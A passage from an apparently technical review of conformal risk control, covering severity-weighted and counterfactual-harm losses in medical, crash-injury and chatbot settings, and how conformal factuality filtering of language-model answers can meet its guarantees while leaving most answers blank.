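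Severity control found more of the right drugs in one of the paper's comparisons, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement reflects longer lists. The original lists included medicines with scores of at least 0.25. Severity control lowered that cutoff to 0.0675, which made the lists about twice as long. Among medicines for four groups of diseases, the share that the system listed exactly rose from 51.6% to 94.1%, and the share with only a distant match fell from 34.9% to 0.8%.

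They also tried listing the 16 highest-scoring medicines for each patient. This gave a mean severity of 0.2206, lower than the 0.2439 that their method achieved with an average of 16.4 medicines. They conclude that severity control doesn't reduce severity for a given list length. Its advantage is that users can set a severity target directly, without guessing the corresponding false negative rate, and that CRC corrects for the size of the calibration set. With only 25 calibration patients, the mean severity exceeded the 0.25 target in 13% of draws, compared with 40% without the correction.

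A hospital that wants insulin added to the list before laxatives must change how medicines are ranked as well as the loss. It could multiply each score by a severity weight, train the model with errors weighted by severity, or use a lower cutoff for medicines that are dangerous to miss. CRC could then calibrate the new system in the usual way.

Zhou and colleagues use severity weights to guide a diagnostic system's behaviour. Their loss combines a penalty for a wrong leading diagnosis with the severity-weighted share of plausible diagnoses that the final list omits. The system estimates this loss during the conversation and uses held-out cases to correct for underestimates. It plans its questions to reduce the loss, and stops when further questions wouldn't help enough to justify asking them.

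In a test on 490 cases from DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patient records, planning with the clinical loss instead of uncertainty reduced the mean loss by 21.5% and the rate of omitted severe diseases from 39.0% to 29.9%. The system asked slightly fewer questions (3.58 instead of 3.95), and the accuracy of its leading diagnosis barely changed. The drop in severe omissions is more persuasive than the drop in mean loss, because a system is expected to do better on the loss it plans with.

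### Severity compared with the alternative

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses severity to choose between two replies to a chatbot prompt. A language model scores how helpful each reply is, ignoring safety. If the scores differ by more than λ, the system gives the more helpful reply. Otherwise it passes both to a "Guardian", which in this experiment is a rule that picks the less severe reply. Severity is rated from 0 (harmless) to 3 (worst), and the loss is the severity of the chosen reply minus that of the less severe one. Raising λ sends more pairs to the Guardian and so reduces the loss.

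If both replies have a severity of 3, the loss is zero whichever one the user receives. This makes some sense as a measure of the system's choice, since it had no harmless reply to pick, but less sense as a measure of harm, because the user still receives a dangerous reply. A company that wanted to limit harm could use the severity itself as the loss, but its system would then need a safe option, such as refusing to answer.

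The experiment couldn't measure how much this matters. The dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has about 90,000 prompts with two replies each. Overman and Bayati kept only the 3,552 pairs in which the replies differed in severity and the more helpful reply wasn't the safer one, choosing these as the hardest cases. In ordinary use, pairs with equally severe replies would add zeros to the calibration losses, so CRC would probably produce a less cautious λ even though the system would still give some users dangerous replies.

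On the retained pairs, the method met every target on average. Always choosing the reply that the model scored as more helpful gave a mean loss of 0.676. With a target of 0.30, the mean loss was 0.245, and the Guardian determined the choice in about 72% of the pairs. The share of chosen replies that human annotators had judged more helpful fell from 51.9% to 32.5%.

The severity labels may be unreliable. Overman and Bayati removed every pair in which the more helpful reply was also the safer one, so the Guardian, used alone, should never have picked the more helpful reply, but it did in 15.6% of pairs. The dataset labels which reply is safer separately from how severe each reply is, and the two kinds of label seem to disagree in about one in six of these pairs.

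### When the weights are far apart

Suppose missing a mild case has a loss of 1 and missing a severe case has a loss of 100. The largest possible loss, B, is then 100, and CRC counts the new case at that maximum. With a target of 0.5, 100/(n+1) must be at most 0.5 even if every calibration loss is zero, so the user needs at least 199 calibration cases. If every miss had a loss of 1, a single case could be enough. With 999 calibration cases, the losses can total at most 500, including the 100 for the new case. The remaining 400 allows four severe misses or 400 mild ones among the calibration cases.

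Dividing the losses by 100, so that they run from 0 to 1, doesn't solve the problem. If the user also divides the target by 100, to 0.005, the rule is the same and still needs 199 cases. If the user instead picks a strict-looking target such as 0.05, the guarantee may become worthless. Each missed mild case now has a loss of only 0.01, so if 1% of cases are severe, a system that misses everything has a mean loss of 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, well below the target.

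*CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) weights errors by severity in predicting injuries from records of about four million road crashes in Texas. Police rate each driver's injury on a five-level scale from no injury to death, and the system gives a range of plausible levels for each record. If the recorded level falls outside the range, the loss is the cost of that injury divided by the cost of a death, using US government estimates of crash costs.

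About 82% of the drivers were uninjured and only 0.3% died, so even missing every injury would give an average loss of about 0.005. Rafe and Das had planned targets between 0.01 and 0.10, all too high to have any effect. They were also too high for a simpler loss that counted only missed deaths. CRC selected the least cautious setting, and the resulting ranges left out 62.4% of deaths. The guarantee still held, because those missed deaths made up only 0.19% of all records. When Rafe and Das lowered the target to 0.0005, the system missed 16.2% of deaths. They advise agencies to set the target well below the share of records that are fatal, and to report the miss rate among deaths alongside the guarantee.

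Large weights also magnify the effect of errors in the labels. Rafe and Das cite a Wisconsin study that linked police reports to medical records for 120,534 crash victims. The police and medical severity ratings agreed in only 51% of cases, and the police often recorded an injury as less serious than it was.

To allow for under-reporting, Rafe and Das assign each missed record the loss for the next level up and widen the ranges to include neighbouring levels. They assume that at most 2% of ratings are wrong by more than this. Since any of those cases could be a death, they add 0.02 to the limit on the loss. This addition is about four times the average loss from missing every recorded injury, so the limit is useless at any target. They instead use a limit on missed deaths alone, which needs no such allowance but assumes that the police never record a death as a lesser injury. They point out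 that this assumption can fail if a driver dies after the police have filed the report.

Zhou and colleagues keep their loss between 0 and 1 in a different way. For each patient, they divide the weight of the omitted diagnoses by the total weight of all that patient's plausible diagnoses. This avoids a large B, but a diagnosis's weight now matters only relative to the same patient's other plausible diagnoses. If the system omits all of a patient's plausible diagnoses, the omission loss is 1 whether they are all mild or all life-threatening.

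Even with a modest severity scale, the reserve must match the largest possible loss. Replies in Overman and Bayati's paper can differ in severity by as much as 3, but the paper's rule reserves only 1. With 500 calibration cases and a target of 0.10, reserving 1 instead of 3 raises the permitted mean loss from 0.094 to 0.098, which hardly matters. With 50 cases, it would nearly double the permitted mean loss, from 0.042 to 0.082.

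### Reducing the reserve

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, from October 2026, starts from a rule by Yeh and colleagues (2025) that reserves only the largest loss possible at the setting being considered, instead of B. In one of its examples, a severe case has a loss of 1 − λ and a mild case has half that. With two calibration cases, both mild, and a target of 0.5, the calibration losses plus the reserve can total at most 1.5. The calibration losses sum to 1 − λ. CRC adds a reserve of 1, so it needs λ = 0.5. Yeh and colleagues' rule adds only 1 − λ, the largest loss any case can have, so λ = 0.25 is enough.

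The paper then adds a step called recertification to use up the leftover budget. The user adds a possible new case to the calibration set, leaves out each of the n + 1 cases in turn, and sums the current rule's losses on the omitted cases. If the total is less than (n+1)α, each case gets an equal share of the difference. After doing this for every possible new case, the user can choose a less cautious setting, as long as no possible case's loss rises by more than its share. In the example, one round lowers λ from 0.25 to 0.2, and further rounds bring it towards 0.125. The result is never more cautious than CRC, and the guarantee still holds.

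One test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a target risk of 15% and 50 images in each calibration set. Repeated recertification raised the mean risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and shortened the average list from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

To use these methods, the user must know how large the loss could be for any case that might occur. With weights of 1 and 100 and an ordinary score cutoff, the methods may not help much, because a model can give a severe case a score close to zero. A loss of 100 then remains possible until the system flags almost everything. The user could avoid this by designing the cautious settings to flag certain dangerous conditions whatever their scores. If that covers every severe case, the largest possible loss at those settings is 1. With a target of 0.5, selecting one of those settings would then take only one calibration case with no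 loss, instead of 199.

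## The view that the loss should measure effects on decisions and people

A severity-weighted loss still scores the system's output. It counts insulin missing from the list as a grave error even when the ward doctor knows that the patient is diabetic and prescribes it anyway. A list with no errors can also do harm if having it leads the doctor to skip a conversation in which the patient would have mentioned an allergy.

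On this view, an output hurts someone only through what a person does with it, so the loss should compare what happens with the system to what would have happened without it. The loss that Overman and Bayati used for chatbots compared two replies, not what happened to the people who read them.

### What counts as being worse off

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Since 80% of patients survive under either treatment, a loss that records deaths is the same for both. But half of the patients whom the second treatment kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first harms none. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the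 first treatment.

Their definition follows the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person who would have been better off without it. The amount of harm is how much worse the person's outcome is than it would have been under some default action, or zero if it is no worse. Benefit is how much better the outcome is, or zero if it is no better. Richens and colleagues prove that average benefit minus average harm equals the change in the average outcome. Here the harmless treatment has a benefit of 30 percentage points and no harm, while the other has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10, so each improves survival by 30 points.

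Whether something counts as harmful depends on the default it is compared with. For a new drug, the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent decision it might be standard clinical practice. A hospital could compare its software with an unaided doctor or with the software it used last year, and the same output might be harmful by only one of these comparisons.

Care can also be poor when a system does no harm in this sense. If a doctor would have missed a diagnosis alone and misses it with the system too, the system has done no harm, even if the patient dies. A system that changes nothing always meets the users' harm limit, so they need a further aim, such as accuracy, to choose among the systems that meet it.

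### Experts who must choose from a list

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) turned this idea into a loss for CRC in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. In their setting, an expert must classify something, such as a photograph, by choosing from a list that a classifier produces. As with the medicine lists, a higher λ gives a longer list. At λ = 1 the list holds every possible answer, so the expert is in effect working alone.

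Requiring experts to choose from the classifier's list can make them more accurate on average, and they don't have to learn when to trust the classifier. However, the list may leave out an answer that the expert knows is right. Straitouri and colleagues say the system causes harm when an expert would have been right without the list but is wrong with it.

Straitouri and colleagues define harm slightly differently from Richens and colleagues, who start with what happened under the system and ask what would have happened without it. Someone would have to deploy the system, and perhaps harm people, to collect that data. Straitouri and colleagues start with the answers experts gave alone and ask what those experts would have answered with the list, so a hospital can estimate the harm before it deploys the system.

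The comparison is still incomplete, because nobody sees what the same expert would have picked from the list on the same occasion. The expert is bound to be wrong if the right answer isn't on the list. Even if it is, a shorter list could conceivably confuse an expert who would have been right alone. The paper offers a strong assumption and a weaker one to deal with this possibility.

The strong assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, is that removing wrong answers from a list never causes an expert who would have been right to go wrong. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the expert would be right without the list and the right answer is missing from it. No experiment can verify the assumption, since it concerns one person facing two different lists at the same moment.

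The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is that removing wrong answers from the list doesn't lower the probability that experts choose correctly among cases with the same features and the same right answer. Researchers can test this by showing different lists to different people.

The weaker assumption can hold when the stronger one fails. Suppose Ann and Ben classify the same photograph. With the full list, Ann picks the right answer and Ben picks a wrong one. With a shorter list that still contains the right answer, Ben is right and Ann is wrong. The success rate is 50% both times, which satisfies the weaker assumption, but the shorter list has harmed Ann.

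Under the weaker assumption, the data give only a range for the harm:

P(right alone, truth off the list) ≤ harm ≤ P(right alone, truth off the list) + P(wrong alone, truth on the list).

### A hundred cases

Suppose a hospital records what its experts answered alone in 100 cases, then checks which lists the system would have shown them.

| | Truth on the list | Truth off the list |
|---|---|---|
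| Expert right alone | 75 | 4 |
| Expert wrong alone | 15 | 6 |

Under the strong assumption, the system would harm 4% of cases. Under the weaker one, the harm lies between 4% and 19%.

The 15 cases in which the expert was wrong without the list count towards harm because they limit the number of errors elsewhere, even though the system can't make those answers any worse. In the 90 cases with the truth on the list, the experts made 15 errors without it, and the weaker assumption implies that they would make no more than 15 on average with it. At worst, all of these errors would fall on cases that the experts would have got right without the list. Adding the four cases with the truth off the list gives a worst-case total of 19.

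Ordinary conformal prediction would count all ten lists that omit the correct answer as errors, even though the expert would have been wrong anyway in six of them. Its 10% miss rate overstates the harm by a factor of 2.5 under the strong assumption, but under the weaker one it could also understate the harm by almost half.

The table also shows how a system can improve accuracy and still do harm. Working alone, the experts are right in 79 cases. With the list, under the strong assumption, they still get 75 of those right and may also get right some of the 15 they would have got wrong. If they get ten of those right, their accuracy rises to 85%, but four people get a wrong answer who would have got a right one without the system.

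### Putting the harm into CRC

Under the strong assumption, the loss is 1 if the expert answers correctly alone and the right answer is not on the list, and 0 otherwise. Lengthening the list never removes the right answer, so the loss never rises with λ, and it is zero at λ = 1. The standard CRC rule therefore applies, and the calibration set needs only one extra item per case, the expert's own answer. With 99 cases and a target of 0.05, the rule allows at most four cases with a loss of 1. Any λ above the one CRC selects also meets the target, so the user can choose whichever of these gives the best accuracy.

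The upper limit under the weaker assumption is harder to control because one part of it falls as λ rises while the other grows. Straitouri and colleagues divide the target between the two parts and calibrate each separately. This gives a smallest and a largest permitted λ, and the user can choose any value between them, if such a value exists.

That upper limit can be very loose. At λ = 1 the experts work alone, so the harm is zero by definition, but the upper limit equals their error rate because the correct answer is always on the list. In the paper's main experiment, simulated experts working alone were right 77.1% of the time, so the upper limit at λ = 1 would be about 23%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their limits is often large.

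Straitouri and colleagues ran their tests on photographs that other researchers had distorted with different amounts of noise. One dataset held 32,431 answers from 145 people who sorted the photographs into 16 categories on their own. The team combined these answers with five classifiers that are now old, and used 10% of the data for calibration. They set the limit on harm at 1% or 5% and repeated the test on 50 random splits.

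Every system that shortened the list caused some harm. The values of λ that CRC accepted usually kept the harm within the limit, though with so little calibration data it often rejected other values that were also safe. On the noisiest photographs in the test, the λ with the highest accuracy exceeded the 1% limit, so users had to give up some accuracy to meet it. On easier photographs, there was hardly any trade-off.

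Since these people had worked alone, the accuracy figures came from a statistical model of how they would choose from a list. A larger dataset, with 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who did choose from lists, showed the same trade-off. The researchers also used it to test the weaker assumption. When the list contained the correct answer, people were more accurate with shorter lists, as long as the photographs weren't too easy. There were too few answers per photograph to check each photograph separately, so the researchers pooled photographs of similar difficulty and could have missed exceptions on individual ones.

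The harm figures in the main results all come from the formula that relies on the strong assumption. The tests therefore support the calibration and show that a trade-off exists, but they can't show that the formula counts every person the system would harm. The formula also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, which Straitouri and colleagues list as a limitation. A user could multiply the loss by a severity weight, but large weights require more calibration data.

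### Why a trial can't count the people harmed

When an expert has to choose from a list that omits the correct answer, at least part of the harm is certain. Most interventions, including drugs and conversations with a chatbot, don't make harm certain. Each person either receives the intervention or doesn't, so nobody observes the outcome that person would have had otherwise.

Suppose a large randomised trial finds a success rate of 90% with a treatment and 80% without it. Two different populations of 100 people would give these figures.

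| What would happen to each person | No harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 80 | 70 |
| Succeeds only with the treatment | 10 | 20 |
| Succeeds only without the treatment (harmed) | 0 | 10 |
| Fails either way | 10 | 0 |

In both populations, 90 people succeed if everyone receives the treatment and 80 if nobody does. The harm rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and a larger trial wouldn't narrow the range.

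Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that this is the narrowest range the data allow. The upper limit is the smaller of the success rate without treatment (80% here) and the failure rate with it (10%), since a harmed person would succeed without treatment and fail with it. The lower limit is the amount by which treatment reduces the success rate, or zero if it doesn't. If the success rate is 50% both with and without treatment, the harm rate could be anything from 0 to 50%.

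Information about individuals can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test picks out exactly the 10% of people who fail with the treatment. If they would all fail without it too, the treatment harms nobody. If they would all succeed without it, the harm rate is 10%. Kallus shows that a trial can determine the exact rate only in cases like these, where people with the same characteristics all have the same outcome with the treatment or all have the same outcome without it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) separates a treatment's direct and indirect harms, but it too can only derive limits on each.

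### Conformal policy learning

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, accept that individual harm cannot be observed, so they control the worst case. Their method decides who should receive a treatment and guarantees that a new person has at most probability α of receiving it and doing worse because of it. If the method decides for 1,000 people with α = 0.025, the expected number harmed is at most 25.

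The method uses data from a randomised experiment with a yes-or-no outcome. The treatment harms someone if they would fail with it and succeed without it. Jin and Egami therefore flag everyone who received the treatment and failed, and everyone who didn't receive it and succeeded. This proxy label covers every harmed person, whichever group they were in. It also covers many people who would have had the same outcome either way, so it can overstate harm but can't understate it.

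How much the method overstates harm depends on whether it uses treated or untreated people. If the success rate is 90% with treatment and 80% without, the method would flag 10% of treated people but 80% of untreated people, so the treated group gives a much closer limit on harm. The untreated group may give a closer limit for people who rarely succeed without treatment. Jin and Egami propose selective calibration, which uses a model to predict which group is more informative for each kind of person and calibrates only on people from that group.

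They then rank people by how favourable the treatment looks for them, for example by dividing the predicted benefit by the worst-case harm rate. For each new person they calculate

p = (1 + number of flagged calibration people who rank at least as favourably) / (1 + number of calibration people)

and give the treatment only if p is at most α. With 99 calibration people and α = 0.05, at most four flagged people may rank as favourably as the new person. The inequality has the same form as the CRC rule with a maximum loss of 1, where a calibration person has a loss of 1 if the method flagged them and the rule would treat them.

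In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds even if the models are poor, because they affect only the ranking and the choice of calibration group. Unusually for a loss label, the proxy label is often wrong about individuals but always errs on the safe side. With only observational data, the guarantee is approximate, and either the model of who receives the treatment or the model of outcomes has to be accurate. In simulations where both were wrong, the harm rate could moderately exceed the limit.

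The harm rate counts harmed people as a share of everyone, including those who don't receive the treatment. A rule that treats only 5% of people could therefore harm half the people it treats and still meet a limit of 2.5%. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 2.5% of people meets the limit whatever the treatment does.

They tested the method on an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked with a version of ChatGPT. The chatbot tried to talk people in the treated group out of their theory and held neutral conversations with the others. The original study found that the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average and the effect lasted at least two months.

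Jin and Egami counted an outcome as a success if a person's belief score ended below 50. By this definition, a person is harmed if their score would end below 50 after a neutral conversation but not after a persuasive one. With a limit of 2.5%, the results for the 667 people in the test set were as follows.

| Who receives the persuasive conversation | People treated | Estimated limit on the harm rate | Estimated success rate |
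|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 27.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| A random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal policy learning, aiming for most successes | 605 | 2.47% | 25.4% |
| Conformal policy learning, aiming to treat most people | 615 | 2.07% | 25.0% |

The method treated more than 90% of people and kept most of the benefit. Based on the two success rates alone, the harm rate from treating everyone could be as high as 10%. Adding information about individuals, which included their politics, their trust in AI and the text of the theory they described, reduced that limit to about 4%.

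But the method may not have prevented any harm. The harm figures are worst-case estimates, and the true rate could be zero even if everyone received the treatment. The estimates for treating everyone and for the two learned rules also have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the evidence that treating everyone would break the limit is weak. If the estimates are right, the rule that aimed for the most successes gave up about 13 successes among the 667 people and removed at most ten possible harms, so someone who weighs harm and benefit equally would treat everyone.

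The cutoff at 50 also affects who counts as harmed. A person counts as harmed if a persuasive conversation leaves their score at 51 when it would otherwise have been 49, but not if it leaves their score at 100 when it would otherwise have been 60.

### Prediction sets designed for a decision

Some researchers have instead tried to make prediction sets more useful to the decision-maker. In *Decision-Focused Uncertainty Quantification*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024) keep the ordinary guarantee that the set contains the truth at a stated rate. Among sets that meet it, they seek the one with the lowest user-defined decision loss. In the simplest case, each answer has its own loss, such as the cost of testing for a disease, and the set includes an answer if its probability divided by its loss is high enough.

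One of their examples is a photograph of a skin cancer. The standard method returned nine diagnoses, a mix of benign and malignant conditions that would call for different treatments. Their method returned five, all malignant, so a doctor would have a clearer idea of what to do next. In some of their tests, the decision loss fell by 60–75%.

CRC limits whatever loss the user supplies, whereas this method limits only the rate at which sets omit the truth while minimizing the decision loss. The decision loss in the skin example is also a proxy, because it measures whether the diagnoses belong together in a medical hierarchy, and nobody checked what doctors did with them. A coherent set that omits the truth might even mislead a doctor more than a jumbled one, because five malignant diagnoses for a harmless mole give little reason for doubt.

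Other work specifies how the person will act. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers a cautious user who knows only the set and chooses the action with the best worst case. If the set is {flu, pneumonia}, this user prescribes antibiotics, because needless antibiotics are better than untreated pneumonia. The paper proves that no rule has a better worst case given the coverage guarantee, and designs the sets to suit this user. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) does something similar for a user who minimises worst-case expected loss.

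Real users may not behave like the ideal user. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more credible, and that people respond to sets differently. A guarantee for the ideal user may therefore not hold for a tired doctor who always picks the first item.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) shows that when the action changes the outcome, having a reliable set for each action isn't enough. Suppose a doctor has one set of likely outcomes for surgery and another for drugs, and each is wrong for 10% of patients. If the sets are wrong for different patients, and their errors are too optimistic, the doctor will tend to choose the treatment whose set is wrong. The set for the chosen treatment could then be wrong for 20% of patients. Zheng and Jin instead require coverage of the outcome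 of the action chosen using the sets, and give a method for achieving it.

### Whether the assumptions cost too much

Critics of counterfactual losses say that these losses replace a measurable quantity with one that can't be measured. Anyone with the labels can check what share of polyp pixels a detector missed, but an estimate of harm might be 4% if an untestable assumption holds and up to 19% if it doesn't.

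Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, propose an "interventionist" definition that avoids the problem. Under this definition, a treatment harms a patient if people with the same relevant characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. A randomised trial can measure this. Neither of the treatments that Richens and colleagues imagined would count as harmful, since both raise survival from 50% to 80%.

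They also argue that this is closer to medical practice. When two treatments work equally well in trials, a doctor who chooses either meets the accepted standard of care, even if some patients would have done better on the other. They question why "first, do no harm" should make killing a patient with a treatment worse than letting another die by withholding one, when the right choice would have saved one life in each case.

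How much the disagreement matters depends on how heavily the user weighs harm. In the trial with success rates of 90% and 80%, benefit minus harm is 10 percentage points in both of the possible populations. If harm and benefit count equally, the trial is enough to decide whether to treat. If harm counts three times as much, the treatment is worth 10 points in the population with no harm (10 − 0) and −10 points in the one with most harm (20 − 3 × 10). The decision then depends on the share of patients harmed, which the trial can't determine. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a later reply to critics, that the two approaches always agree about harm and lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. If so, counterfactual losses change decisions mainly where people disagree about how to weigh harm against benefit.

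Supporters can reply that measurable losses need assumptions too. A hospital can't turn a limit on missed pixels into a limit on injuries without assumptions, and these are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the guarantee. Straitouri and colleagues stated their assumptions and tested the weaker one. The reply is fair about openness, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to use a system whose harm could be 4% or 19%. A trial with clinicians could at least measure the average effect.

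A more practical answer is to change how people and the system work together so that the harm can be observed. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the expert first writes down a set of plausible answers, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The AI does harm if it removes the correct answer from the expert's set. Both sets are recorded, so once the correct answer is known, anyone can check for this harm without assuming anything about how people behave.

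The method has one score threshold for keeping the expert's answers and another for adding new ones. It calibrates the first on cases in which the expert's set contained the correct answer, and the second on the remaining cases. Users can therefore set separate limits on how often the AI removes a correct answer and how often it fails to add one that the expert missed.

In a test on very noisy photographs, the two answers that people chose most often included the truth 80% of the time. Harm was limited to 5% of the cases in which people had included the truth. The final sets contained the truth 90% of the time and were smaller, averaging 1.49 answers. In a test on the synthetic patient records of DDXPlus, with a limit of 2%, GPT-5 raised coverage from 87% to 93% and reduced the average set from 1.95 diagnoses to 1.65. The weaker GPT-4o also reached 93%, but its sets averaged 3.14 diagnoses.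 The "expert" sets in this test came from the dataset's own ranked list of diagnoses, so the test doesn't show how the method would work with doctors.

Doctors might also change their behaviour once they know that an AI will edit their answers, perhaps by writing longer sets or thinking less. The new cases would then no longer be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Noorani and colleagues offer a version of the method that adjusts the thresholds after each case and keeps the long-run error rates near their targets however the experts' behaviour changes, provided that someone learns the correct answer each time. But the AI's removals count as harm only when they remove a correct answer that the doctor had included. If doctors become careless and leave the correct answer out of more of their sets, the measured harm could stay at 2% while patients do worse than before the hospital introduced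 the system.

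## The view that a met guarantee can hide useless or unsafe output

A system can also keep its measured loss low by producing less output. If the loss counts only errors in the output, a system that returns blank pages will pass any test based on that loss. Critics of conformal guarantees argue that something close to this happens in practice. A reader told only that 95% of answers met the standard can't tell a reliable system from one that rarely answers.

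Their best evidence comes from conformal factuality, a method for removing unsupported statements from a language model's answers.

### Deleting claims until the rest are supported

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a model's answer into short claims that a person could check separately. The system gives each claim a confidence score, deletes those that score below a threshold, and joins the rest into a new answer. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia, supports every remaining claim.

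To set the threshold, someone labels the claims in the answers to n calibration questions. Suppose one answer has four claims, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the third is unsupported. Any threshold above 0.6 removes it, along with the true claim at 0.3. For each calibration question, the method finds the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim, which is 0.6 in this example. It then sets the threshold from these scores as in ordinary conformal prediction.

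This is CRC with an all-or-nothing loss, which is 1 if the answer keeps any unsupported claim and 0 otherwise. More caution makes the output shorter here, whereas it made the hospital's medicine lists longer. The most cautious setting deletes the whole answer.

An empty answer has a loss of zero because Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as correct if the reference implies it, and any reference implies an answer that asserts nothing. Conformal risk control relies on this because it needs a setting that is safe for every question, and a blank is the only answer that is never wrong. Without the empty answer, nobody could offer a guarantee for a model that makes mistakes on every question. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the threshold may be so high that the outputs are "uninformative or even empty".

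In their own tests, they hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no unsupported claim from about 25% to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only a tenth of the claims.

A partly filtered answer can still be unsafe. Suppose an answer claims that ibuprofen relieves back pain and that people on blood thinners should avoid it. If the warning has the lower score, the system may delete it and keep the claim about pain relief. The remaining claim is true and the loss is zero, but a patient on warfarin would have been better off with no answer.

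### High scores from mostly blank answers

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (September 2026) tested the method on systems that search a document collection before answering. These systems ran up to three rounds of searches, using the results of each round to write the next query. Rehman and Yeh took 60 questions from each of three collections: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages; Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries; and TriviaQA. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on each collection. The same model wrote the answers, split them into claims and labelled the claims, so any errors in its labels affect the results. Rehman and Yeh divided each set of 60 questions into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated the division 100 times.

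Without filtering, between 55.60% and 76.03% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and collection. With filtering at a 95% target, the share rose to between 95.80% and 97.20%. GPT-4o-mini reached 97.20% on HotpotQA and 96.43% on Natural Questions, but most of the answers counted as fully supported were blank.

| Target | Calibration failures allowed | HotpotQA: answers with any claim left | Of these, fully supported | Natural Questions: answers with any claim left | Of these, fully supported |
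|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 79.80% | 76.91% | 64.60% | 70.28% |
| 85% | 3 | 65.73% | 81.61% | 46.43% | 74.34% |
| 90% | 2 | 51.80% | 83.82% | 31.97% | 73.89% |
| 92.5% | 1 | 32.47% | 85.07% | 20.60% | 73.48% |
| 95% | 0 | 10.80% | 78.48% | 9.70% | 71.72% |

On Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% removed most of the answers that were left at 80%, but hardly changed how often the returned answers were fully supported. At the 95% target, about 28% of returned answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

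The true chance may be higher. The last row averages the rate within each of the 100 test sets, most of which had only a handful of surviving answers. On Natural Questions, 9.70% of all test questions had a surviving answer and 3.57% had one with an unsupported claim, so pooling the answers across test sets gives a rate of about 37%. The same calculation gives 26% for HotpotQA.

Other combinations of model and dataset did better. With Llama on Natural Questions, 31.90% of answers were kept at the 95% target, and 92.63% of these were fully supported. With GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, the figures were 48.43% and 95.05%.

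### How much of this comes from the small sample

With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, CRC allows a total loss of 31 × 0.05 = 1.55. It reserves 1 for the new question, and the remaining 0.55 is less than the loss from a single failure. The threshold is therefore the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim across all 30 answers. If the labelling model wrongly marks one high-scoring true claim as unsupported, that mistake alone could leave most of the test answers blank.

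The 97.20% and 96.43% success rates are therefore also almost no evidence about GPT-4o-mini. A new question fails only if it has an unsupported claim that scores higher than every unsupported claim in the calibration set. The chance of that is at most 1 in 31 by exchangeability, so the expected success rate is about 30/31, or 96.8%, for practically any model and any score. At the 90% target, the expected rate is 28/31, or 90.3%, and the six observed rates ranged from 88.70% to 91.33%.

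The study was therefore stricter than its nominal target. Allowing one failure corresponds to a level of 93.5% and allowing none to 96.8%, so an exact 95% level lies about midway between the last two rows of the table. Linear interpolation suggests that about 23% of HotpotQA answers and 16% of Natural Questions answers would remain with a large calibration set. Both figures are a good deal higher than 10%, but most answers would still be blank.

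Work with far more data confirms that sample size isn't the whole explanation. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) used 2,354 calibration questions about health. At a 90% target, the standard method kept only 24% of the claims on average. A better score, which combined four simpler ones, raised this to 39%.

The other cause is Rehman and Yeh's score, which is high when a retrieved document resembles both the question and the claim, as measured by a small language model that converts text into numbers. Such a measure works well for matching topics but poorly for telling true claims from false ones. For example, the claims that a bridge opened in 1932 and that it opened in 1937 resemble the same document about equally. If false claims score as high as true ones, removing nearly all the false ones requires removing nearly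 all the true ones too.

### Measuring what is left

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, propose measures that a blank answer can't satisfy. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the standard name for systems that search before answering.)

| Measure | What it counts | Effect of a blank answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Answers whose remaining claims are all true | Success |
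| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | Failure |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers whose claims are all true | Left out |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information to answer the question | Failure |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among questions whose unfiltered answer had enough | Failure |

The two sufficiency measures are the hardest to satisfy with trivial output. A filter that reduced every biography of Abraham Lincoln to "Lincoln was a man" would score perfectly on the first three measures. The conditional sufficiency measure also separates the filter's failures from the model's, because a filter can't restore information missing from the original answer.

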